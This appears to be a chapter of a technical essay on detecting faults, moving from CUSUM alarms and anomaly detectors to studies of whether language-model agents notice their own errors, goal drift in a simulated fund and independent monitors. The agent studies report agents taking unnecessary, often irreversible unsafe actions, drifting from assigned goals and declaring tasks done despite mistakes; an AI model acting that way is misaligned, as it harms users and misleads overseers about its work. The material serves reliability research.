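For example, a model might predict that the cooling water in a ship's diesel engine should be at 70 °C at the present load and sea temperature, while the sensor reads 88 °C. A fixed alarm at 95 °C would not sound, but the residual is 18 °C. If a healthy engine's residuals scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 °C, 18 °C is nine standard deviations from zero and almost certainly indicates a fault.

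A residual shows a disagreement but not whether the machine, the sensor or the model is wrong. Engineers narrow this down by calculating several residuals from different groups of sensors. A faulty water thermometer shifts only the residuals that use it, while an overheating engine should also shift those for oil and exhaust temperature. Patriot's range gate was in effect a threshold on a residual, but the program never treated a large residual as a sign of a bad prediction.

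A model that keeps learning can hide a slow fault. Suppose the software predicts each reading from a running average of earlier ones,

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1),

with λ = 0.2. If the sensor drifts by a steady amount d per reading, the average follows a little way behind, and the residual settles at d/λ, or 5d. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations per reading gives a residual of 0.05. It is still 0.05 after a thousand readings, when the sensor is ten standard deviations off. The prediction should therefore come from something that does not follow the sensor, such as a physical model or a frozen record of a healthy period.

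The usual starting point for an alarm limit is three standard deviations, or three sigma. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a healthy system exceeds that limit in either direction once in 370 readings on average. The limit works well for large faults, but a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes 44 readings to detect on average, because each reading has only about a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

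### Adding up small deviations

The three-sigma test is slow because it judges each reading alone and then forgets it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

Here x_t is the latest residual in standard deviations, k is a small allowance, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k at each step brings S back towards zero in a healthy system, but S climbs after a lasting upward shift larger than k. A second sum with the sign of x_t reversed detects downward shifts.

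*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, runs the test on simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean that shifts from 50 to 56.6 at the eighth reading. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum changes as follows.

| Reading | Value | Deviation (standard deviations) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
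| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at the fifth shifted reading. None of the readings reaches 65, the three-sigma limit.

The point at which the sum last left zero estimates when the trouble started, which helps an operator decide which past actions to review. In this example the sum left zero at the second reading, six readings before the real shift. The operator would have reviewed more actions than necessary, which is better than reviewing too few.

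Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the method from the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares how likely the readings are if the mean has shifted by δ with how likely they are if it has not. For normally distributed readings in standard deviations, each reading adds

δ(x_t − δ/2)

to the logarithm of that ratio. This is why k should be half the shift that the engineer wants to find. Wald's test ends with a verdict of "shifted" when the ratio is high enough, and a verdict of "not shifted" when it is low enough. A system that runs for months needs a test that never reaches a final "not shifted", and the reset to zero provides it.

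An example in Maghsoodloo's notes, which he uses for another purpose, shows that without the reset, slightly low readings over a long healthy period can hide a later fault. He adds up the deviations of 35 hourly readings from a target of 12 without resetting the sum, and compares the total with a limit of 8.1 + 0.5t, where t is the number of readings. Most of the first 30 readings are a little low, and they bring the sum to −8.1. The last five jump to an average of 14.4, but this raises the sum only to 3.9, against a limit of 25.6, and Maghsoodloo concludes that the process is under control overall. With the reset and an allowance of 0.5, the sums for the last five readings are 2.5, 4.1, 5.5, 6.5 and 9.5, which pass a fixed limit of 8.1 at the fifth reading.

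### Choosing the limit for a long run

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm for the two-sided test with h = 5 and for the three-sigma threshold. The last column adds the average for a higher limit, calculated with a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma threshold | CUSUM, h = 5 | CUSUM, h = 13.6 |
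|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | about 2.6 million |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | about 220 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | about 28 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | about 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | about 6 |

A factory that takes one reading an hour can tolerate a false alarm every 465 readings, because that is one every 19 days. At one reading a second, the same rate produces a false alarm every eight minutes, or more than 5,500 in 30 days, and no crew would keep responding to them. Raising the threshold h to 13.6 reduces false alarms to about one a month, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 28 seconds instead of ten.

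This is a remarkably good bargain, and the approximation explains why. For k = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, with b = h + 1.166,

readings between false alarms ≈ e^b − b − 1

readings to detection ≈ 2(b − 1).

Each extra unit of h multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds only two readings to the detection delay. A plain threshold would have to be set at about 5.1 standard deviations to limit false alarms to one a month, and it would then need some 44,000 readings, or 12 hours, to detect the same shift.

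The plain threshold detects large, sudden faults faster, so engineers often run both tests side by side, according to the textbook. If each of a hundred sensors gives one false alarm a month, the whole set gives more than three a day. To bring the set back to one a month, h must rise by the natural logarithm of 100, to about 18.2, and detection then takes about 37 readings.

The sum can also detect slow drift, but it takes longer than for a sudden shift. If a sensor drifts by a thousandth of a standard deviation per second, the error takes 500 seconds to reach the allowance of 0.5. Ignoring noise, the sum reaches 13.6 about 165 seconds later, when the sensor is off by two-thirds of a standard deviation. A drift that levels off below 0.5 may go undetected for a very long time, so the engineer should choose the allowance, k, based on the largest error the task can tolerate.

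These figures assume that the readings are independent and that the engineer knows the healthy mean and spread. Temperatures taken a second apart are not independent, because each is nearly the same as the one before. One chance deviation is then counted many times, and false alarms are far more frequent than the table shows. Taking readings less often helps, and so does using a model good enough to leave only random noise in the residuals. Either way, the engineer should set h from recordings of the real system and use the formula only as a first guess.

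A restart that clears the memory resets the sum to zero and loses any evidence of drift, so the software should save the sum first. After a repair, there is reason to make the check more sensitive, since the repair may have failed. The textbook describes a 1982 refinement by Lucas and Crosier that starts the sum at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5, if the repair has failed, this cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

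### Unfamiliar inputs to learned components

A camera image can't be checked against a normal range the way a temperature can. An image classifier will usually give an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may do so with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is. The score may be based on the classifier's own confidence, the distance between its internal representation of the image and those of the training images, or the probability that a separate model assigns to the image.

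A detector like this has the same false-alarm problem as any other threshold. Suppose the depot vehicle's camera takes one image a second over a 12-hour night, and the detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary images. That makes about 2,160 false alarms a night. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 80 per cent of those, fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct.

Adding up the flags helps when the change lasts. If the first snow of winter raises the share of flagged images from 5 to 20 per cent, a cumulative sum on the flags could detect the change in under two minutes, with no more than about one false alarm a month, provided the images are independent. But a person lying beside the fence for three seconds adds three flags at most, which is too few to trigger an alarm. To catch such a brief event, the detector has to be accurate enough on single images, or it has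 to be acceptable for the vehicle to pause at every flag.

Better engineering cannot remove some of the limits. A detector divides all possible images into those it flags and those it passes. Let D be the largest difference, over all such divisions, between the share of unfamiliar and the share of familiar images that fall on the flagged side. Then for every detector

catch rate ≤ false-alarm rate + D.

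If unfamiliar scenes mostly produce ordinary camera images, D is small. With D = 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, no detector using that camera can catch more than 35 per cent of unfamiliar scenes, and only a different sensor can raise D.

A second limit is that the designer doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear. A detector that passes 95 per cent of familiar images must leave a large range of possible images unflagged, and it will miss a new kind of scene every time if that kind falls wholly within the range. A published catch rate therefore applies to the kinds of novelty tested and may not hold for others.

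Probability can also be a poor measure of how unusual an input is. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a fault, because nearly all real sequences contain about 600 heads, but a detector that flags only improbable inputs would accept it. Similarly, a model of camera images may assign a high probability to a blank picture, even though something is probably covering the lens.

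A network can misread an ordinary image and interpret a strange one correctly, so an unfamiliar input is not a reliable sign of an error. Someone has to check the outputs when the outcome matters.

### Testing a deployed model while it runs

Suppose a company approved a model with an error rate of 2 per cent, and a person now checks a random sample of its outputs each day. If they run a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level on each day's sample, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the error rate is still 2 per cent. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 per cent.

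A sequential test avoids this because it allows for repeated looks from the start. A test to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent starts with a score of 1. Each wrong output doubles the score (0.04/0.02), and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.96/0.98). As long as the true rate is 2 per cent or lower, the score does not grow on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of it ever reaching 100 to at most 1 per cent, no matter how often anyone looks or how long the test runs.

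If the rate has doubled to 4 per cent, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.0079 per checked output, and the score reaches 100 after roughly 580 outputs. At 50 checks a day, that takes 12 days. If the rate jumps to 10 per cent and the multipliers are set for that rate, it takes about 55 outputs, or little more than a day. Calculating the score takes little computation, so the delay comes mainly from checking the outputs.

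In long runs, the guarantee makes the test slow to detect faults that start late, as Maghsoodloo's example illustrates. During 5,000 outputs at the approved rate, the score shrinks to a tiny fraction of 1. If the model then gets worse, the score needs about 4,000 further outputs to return to its starting value. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this and turns the test into a cumulative sum. The lifetime guarantee no longer holds, because a test with resets will eventually give a false alarm, but the test still guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. At 50 checks a day, a limit of one false alarm a year requires an alarm threshold of about 18,000, and detecting a doubled error rate takes about 25 days. The version with resets is usually better for a system meant to run for months, because the fault may start at any time.

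When nobody can check the outputs, engineers can use the same method to test whether the distribution of the inputs or the model's confidence scores has changed. This gives results within minutes but doesn't measure accuracy. New weather may change the images without making the model less accurate. If an area is newly forbidden, the depot vehicle's old route becomes wrong even though its images haven't changed.

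### What uncrewed ships lose

Every check so far depends on someone having chosen what to measure. A ship's crew also notices things that no one put on a list. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, argue that uncrewed ships lose this routine inspection and will therefore break down sooner. Both have been US Navy surface warfare officers, and Falcone was a ship's chief engineer when they wrote. They argue from engineering reasoning and give no failure rates.

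The main example is the diesel engine, which needs daily attention. Sailors listen for odd noises and look at the lubricating oil. Even when a little water or grit in the oil is within the permitted limits, an experienced engineer may recognize it as a sign that a part is wearing out. In 2021 the Office of Naval Research asked industry for a power source that could run for more than 4,000 hours without scheduled maintenance, which means over 166 days without these daily inspections.

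Instruments can recover some of this loss. A cumulative sum detects a value that creeps upward while staying within limits, provided the ship carries a sensor for particles in the oil, or a microphone and a good model of how the engine should sound. A clogged seawater inlet changes the pressure, which is easy to measure. Detection is then as good as a sailor's, perhaps better, but no one is there to clean the inlet or push a loose circuit card back into its slot.

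Panter and Falcone's more worrying point is that the computers and network that watch the engine and the cooling plant also depend on them for electricity and cold air. If cooling starts to fail, the computers may overheat and lose data just when the data matter most. No choice of k or h will fix this common-cause error. A battery and a small separate processor for the most important alarms would at least let the ship report that it is in trouble.

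Reporting by radio is risky for a warship because an enemy can use the signals to locate it. IBM's uncrewed *Mayflower* crossed the Atlantic in 2022 in constant contact with a team on shore, which learned of an electrical fault before it became serious. A naval vessel that has to stay hidden cannot send a heartbeat every ten seconds, and while it is silent, its commanders cannot tell whether it is hiding or has lost power.

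## Whether language-model agents catch their own mistakes

Software can compare the temperature of a ship's cooling water with the value that a model predicts, but most steps a language-model agent takes have no predicted value to compare against. When an agent edits a file or orders stock, the only component that could recognise a mistake is often the language model that made it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents respond to most problems that produce an error message and miss many of those that don't.

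### After the first mistake

The most detailed evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues' study, which found the deleted experiment. It covered 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. The agents worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. The biology runs averaged 10 steps and the terminal runs 33, and the longest runs had 200. A labelled selection of 1,423 runs forms a public benchmark called TRAVERSE.

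Rahman and colleagues counted a step as an error if the agent committed to a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. They allow that a later step can offset an error, although the last condition, taken literally, would make recovery impossible. Two people independently marked the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the first two people's agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on where it was.

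People did not judge everything, and some of the best-known figures depend on models.

| Question | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Where was the first mistake? | People |
| Was each step right? (terminal and software runs) | Labels from existing collections, which the team verified and standardised |
| Did the run recover? | The task's own pass-or-fail check |
| Did the agent notice? | Two judge models |
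| What type of mistake was it, and did an earlier one cause it? | Two judge models |
| Was an action unsafe? | A keyword search, then two judge models |

"Recovered" means the run eventually passed, and "noticed" means the agent's written reasoning later acknowledged the mistake. An agent can therefore recover without noticing the mistake.

Agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5 per cent of runs. In 38.5 per cent they never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6 per cent they carried on regardless, for example by making new mistakes or declaring the task done. When they did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake about one time in seven.

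Only 13.7 per cent of these runs combined all three problems. If the problems were independent, the share would be 0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726, or 19 per cent. The actual share is lower partly because many software agents that missed their mistakes still solved the task. Software agents overlooked the error while reasoning in 76 per cent of cases but solved the task in 72 per cent. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of tasks.

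Rahman and colleagues attribute this contrast to differences in feedback. When a software agent breaks something, a failing test reveals the error, and a passing test later confirms the repair. An agent working in a terminal can see that a command failed, but it rarely gets confirmation that the whole job is now right, so it can detect an error and still be unable to fix it.

That is plausible, but the two groups also differ in their tasks, models and harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools). The pattern recurred under all four harnesses examined, so the harness is an unlikely cause, but task difficulty remains a possible one. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery rates, the noticing rates and the comparison between domains "directional" because they rest on smaller samples. Nearly three-quarters of all runs were terminal work, so the overall recovery rate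 mostly describes that domain. The figures on first mistakes exclude the about 43 per cent of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1 per cent of the 6,967 mistakes, but the judge models classed only 35 per cent of these actions as new errors. The rest followed from earlier errors. Errors in reasoning, memory and assumptions about the available tools were classed as new in 69 to 75 per cent of cases. An alarm that responds to failed commands will therefore often sound several steps after the original error.

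### Errors as a chain

The step labels allow a simple calculation. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Suppose that a run has two states, right and wrong, and that the chance of an error depends only on the step before. Let a be the chance of an error after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong one. In the long run, the share of wrong steps, w, must reproduce itself from one step to the next:

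w = (1 − w)a + wb, which gives w = a / (1 + a − b).

For software repair this is 0.030/0.626, or 4.8 per cent. If the first step has the same chance a of a mistake as a step that follows a correct one, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − a)ⁿ.

| | Software repair | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
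| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average length of a series of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of 28 steps without a mistake | 43% | 22% |
| Chance of 200 steps without a mistake | 0.2% (1 in 440) | 0.002% (1 in 54,000) |

Software runs average 28 steps. After a correct step, a software agent gets the next one wrong 3.0 per cent of the time, which makes a mistake almost certain over 200 steps. That rate would have to fall to 0.35 per cent for the agent to have an even chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake.

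In 84.1 per cent of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. The chain can account for this without concealment. In the chain, 89 to 95 per cent of all steps are correct, so most runs would end on a correct step whether or not they failed, and checking only the last step would miss most failures.

The model describes the software agent's decisions but not their effects. The agent returns to sensible decisions after an average of 1.7 wrong steps, but a directory it deleted during those steps remains deleted. The model also accounts for only the previous step, even though the judge models classified 58 per cent of errors in the first third of a run as new rather than inherited, compared with 39 per cent in the last third.

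The most serious omission is variation between runs. Suppose that no error ever caused another, but one run in ten was so hard for its agent that 44 per cent of its steps were wrong, while the error rate in the other nine was 0.4 per cent. The error rate would then be 41 per cent after a wrong step and 3.0 per cent after a correct one, almost exactly as in the software runs. But about 40 per cent of runs would complete 200 steps without a mistake, compared with 0.2 per cent in the chain. The labels don't show whether a wrong step causes the next one or is only a sign of a hard task. Finding out requires changing an agent's past errors while keeping the task the same.

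### When past errors are in the context

A language model produces each new piece of text from its context, which for an agent includes the instructions, its earlier actions and their results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in the context cause further errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

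Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the starting total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The task had not changed, so the errors themselves must have caused the drop, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This may happen because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers most likely continues with another wrong answer.

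Larger models did better with long histories, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise reports that earlier mistakes can mislead models that were confident at first. For Gemma2 9B, a small model, the correlation between per-problem accuracy with and without errors in the context was 0.30 after two errors and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on different problems, the correlation was 0.73 after two errors, so the effect probably varies considerably between models.

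Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

This matters less for an agent that acts on the world. In the adding task, a model can ignore everything except the latest total, but a software agent can't ignore its earlier edits, because they are in the files it has to work on. To see how common self-conditioning is in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20, 33 and 48 per cent resembled it. They based these estimates on descriptions of what went wrong, not on an experiment.

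Writing the state down helps with some errors. The models in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) kept a written counter correctly when each turn only added one. The paper also discusses an experiment by Pai and Xian in which agents lost track, over a series of 196 dependent tool calls, of the round number, which was never written down.

### When a tool returns a wrong value

Agents also take in errors from their tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) used a layer of software between agents and their tools to inject faults. The study tested six models, in three pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family, on 24 tasks such as booking travel, trading and managing files. Each trial contained at most one fault. Three types of fault produced an explicit error: the tool timed out, was unavailable or rejected a parameter because its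 name had supposedly changed. With the fourth type, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool. A judge model received each result and the agent's next message, but no information about whether there had been a fault, and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder in 85.9 per cent of the 92 trials that both assessed.

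| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

Agents detected the three types of explicit error at almost identical rates, between 91.2 and 91.6 per cent, although the errors call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond much more to error messages than to the content of results. An agent only has to read an error message, but to notice a wrong value it must compare that value with something else, such as a fuel level with the size of the tank.

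The reports on correct results make the middle figure look better than it is. If agents report a problem 26.8 per cent of the time by coincidence, the share of wrong values that they really detect, d, follows from

0.588 = d + (1 − d) × 0.268,

which gives about 44 per cent. As an alarm, this would be nearly useless. If one tool result in 100 were wrong and the same rates applied to every call, only about one report in 46 would concern a wrong value.

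The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They did not recover more often. This does not contradict Sinha and colleagues, because ignoring one's own earlier answers is a different skill from questioning a tool's result. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. The models were also small or fairly old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may do better.

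Kraishan also measured the effect of the faults by comparing each trial's final state with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time. Runs with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4 per cent of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9 per cent. However, this measure misses an important kind of harm. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to a customer, the final state of the account is correct but the customer has received false information.

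### Asking an agent to check its work

In 2023, researchers proposed influential methods for getting agents to look for their own mistakes. As Kraishan describes them, Reflexion had an agent write lessons for itself after a failed attempt, and Self-Refine had a model repeatedly criticise and revise its own output. Both methods assume that somebody or something has already identified the problem, and later studies were less encouraging. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites a critique which found that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning without external grounding, such as a test result.

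Kraishan added a line to the instructions of agents running on two Claude models, telling them to check after every tool call in a task whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. Kraishan tested only one wording on these two models, so another prompt might work. In an earlier experiment that Kraishan discusses, Sun and colleagues found that a short warning helped models judge a single tool result when asked to. Finding an anomaly may be harder for an agent that is also carrying out a plan.

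Checking can also introduce errors. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole running total at every turn before adding the next number. Gemma3 models became more accurate at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and some of their recalculations contained arithmetic mistakes.

Training may work better than instructions. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from errors without help. According to a judge model, 83.7 per cent of its runs contained errors, and the model later corrected only 18.7 per cent of the wrong steps. To train it, they looked for points where two attempts at the same task had diverged or where the agent had looped. They restored a saved state from that part of the run, had a stronger model write a hint about what to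 reconsider, and let the agent continue. Training rewarded the new attempt if it ended better than the original. They left the hints out of the text used for the training updates so that the agent would learn to recover without them.

Average performance rose on both benchmarks Li and Cai used, which suggests that recovery is partly a skill agents can learn. But they also cite a benchmark by Liu and colleagues in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

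### Running a business for months

A run of 30 steps provides little evidence about a system that operates for half a year. Researchers study longer periods by having agents manage simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had an agent run one vending machine. Each subtask was very simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger benchmark from a different team. Each agent ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chose products and prices, ordered stock that took three days to arrive, and paid 35 yuan for each day's visit to a machine. Most of the simulated demand was based on sales records from a real vending company, but the researchers set how customers reacted to prices. They compared five models with an ordinary program that estimated demand from the previous 30 days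 and restocked weekly.

| Operator | Average net assets after 180 days (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All 15 agent runs ended with more than the starting capital. In each of its three runs, GPT-6.1 Sol beat a program that follows fixed rules without a language model, but the other four models did worse than that program. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. The season and the stock had changed by then, so Shi and colleagues do not claim that the agents' decisions got worse.

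Individual runs show that an agent can correct a mistake and later repeat it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when the warehouse had only three units left. The simulator rejected all four requests, and the agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way. The error message had led the agent to fix the rejected requests but had not changed whatever produced the plan. The agent had a notebook for recording such lessons, which remained available even when the software condensed its earlier history.

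Kimi K3 made a costlier mistake that produced no error message. Between days 136 and 169, it placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of the products had not sold at all in that period. It already had 2,158 units of one such product in the warehouse when it ordered another 80. Every order was valid, so the simulator accepted it. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are. They tested each model three times in a single simulated world.

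### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently while pursuing the wrong objective. Researchers call a gradual departure from the assigned objective goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions. With S invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M in stocks that work against it, and a total budget T, they measured drift as

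0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T.

A fund entirely in the right stocks scores 0 and one entirely in the wrong stocks scores 1. A fund with three-quarters of its money in the right stocks and the rest in the wrong ones scores 0.25.

Over 30 steps, the older model GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, while all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. The researchers then let the newer models take over the fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its full history in their context. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift, a weakness that a test starting every agent with a clean history would have missed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the stock-trading experiments used ten runs for each condition, so the ranking is less useful than the method.

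In a variant, the agent had to reduce emissions first, then pursue profit once it passed a set threshold. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund through the first phase and for ten steps after the switch, and then another model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten more steps. Most of the others identified the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the stocks the fund already held, so the fund still did not match the new goal. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently only when the instructions stated that the budget included stocks already held, so some apparent drift is a response to unclear instructions.

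*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts. In binding drift, the goal and the objects it concerns are both in the context, but the model loses the connection between them. For example, an agent may still have the instruction to preserve one customer's records and a list of all the customers' files, but fail to match the instruction to the right file. Repeating the goal should help with commitment drift, while a written record that names the exact file seems more promising for binding drift.

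### What a builder can do

Software repair provides the best evidence for tests, because agents there often succeeded despite missing their own mistakes. The earlier chain of steps gives a rough idea of how much tests can help. Suppose a software agent works through 200 steps in blocks of ten and runs a test after each block. If the test fails, the system restores the state from before the block and the agent tries again. If each step has a 97 per cent chance of being correct, a block has a 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, chance of being free of mistakes. The chance that all 20 accepted blocks are free of mistakes depends on what share of the bad blocks the test catches.

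| Share of bad blocks that the test catches | Chance that all 200 accepted steps are clean | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 200 |
| One in seven | 0.5% | 208 |
| 90% | 50% | 262 |
| 99% | 93% | 270 |

When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed a first mistake roughly one time in seven. At that rate, checking achieves almost nothing, while a good test makes a large difference for about a third more work. The calculation assumes that the system can undo every bad block, but it cannot undo a sent payment or restore a deleted directory without a backup. It also assumes that misses are independent and that the test never rejects good work.

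A test can detect only the problems its writer anticipated. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that passed their tests. None was necessary for the task, and 75 per cent were irreversible. A keyword search for dangerous commands missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions. A check before an irreversible action therefore has to examine what the action would affect as well as how the command is worded.

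Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed accurate for longer when the context held only the most recent turns, and that shorter windows gave better results. However, their adding task suits this method unusually well because the latest total contains all the information needed to continue. An agent repairing software may need to remember why it rejected an approach 50 steps ago. The investment fund case showed that switching to a better model is no substitute for clearing the history.

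Restarting from a checked summary is a compromise in which the agent starts again with a short account of the task and its current state. The case for it is indirect, because it combines the benefits of a shorter context and a written record of the state, but neither experiment tested a summary of real work. The summary would also need to be based on direct checks of the current state, not on the agent's memory of what it did. For a software project, that means the current files, the latest test results and a list of actions that nobody can undo. If the agent writes the summary and nobody checks it, any false belief in it passes into the new context without the evidence against it. A fund that holds the wrong stocks will still hold them after a restart, so the summary should list mistakes to reverse as well as the remaining work.

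**Outside feedback.** Kraishan recommends checking values when they enter the agent's context. Ordinary code can reject a fuel level greater than the tank's capacity every time, whereas an agent may overlook it. Such code only works for limits that someone can state in advance. Drift is harder to catch. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it emerges gradually from actions that are individually plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after much wasted effort. The paper proposes a second model that watches the run and intervenes. General-purpose models often lack the skills for this. Of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges, the best found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed software and terminal runs.

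## Adding a monitor that does not share the system's errors

A second check can only catch errors that it doesn't share with the system. Suppose that 30 per cent of a system's errors also affect its monitor, perhaps because both read the same sensor, and that the monitor misses one in ten of the rest by chance. Overall it misses

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37,

or 37 per cent of errors. Adding more monitors with the same weakness barely helps, even if their chance misses are independent of each other.

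| Errors that the system shares with its monitors | One monitor misses | Two monitors miss | Three monitors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |

One monitor that shares 5 per cent of the system's errors does better than any number of monitors that share 30 per cent. Shared errors rarely show up in normal operation, because the monitor raises no alarm when they occur. Some of the best evidence on the proportion of shared errors comes from experiments in which different people wrote programs to do the same job.

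### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, two would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with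 those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, calculates that about 127 inputs, a tenth as many, would have caused shared failures if the programs had failed independently.

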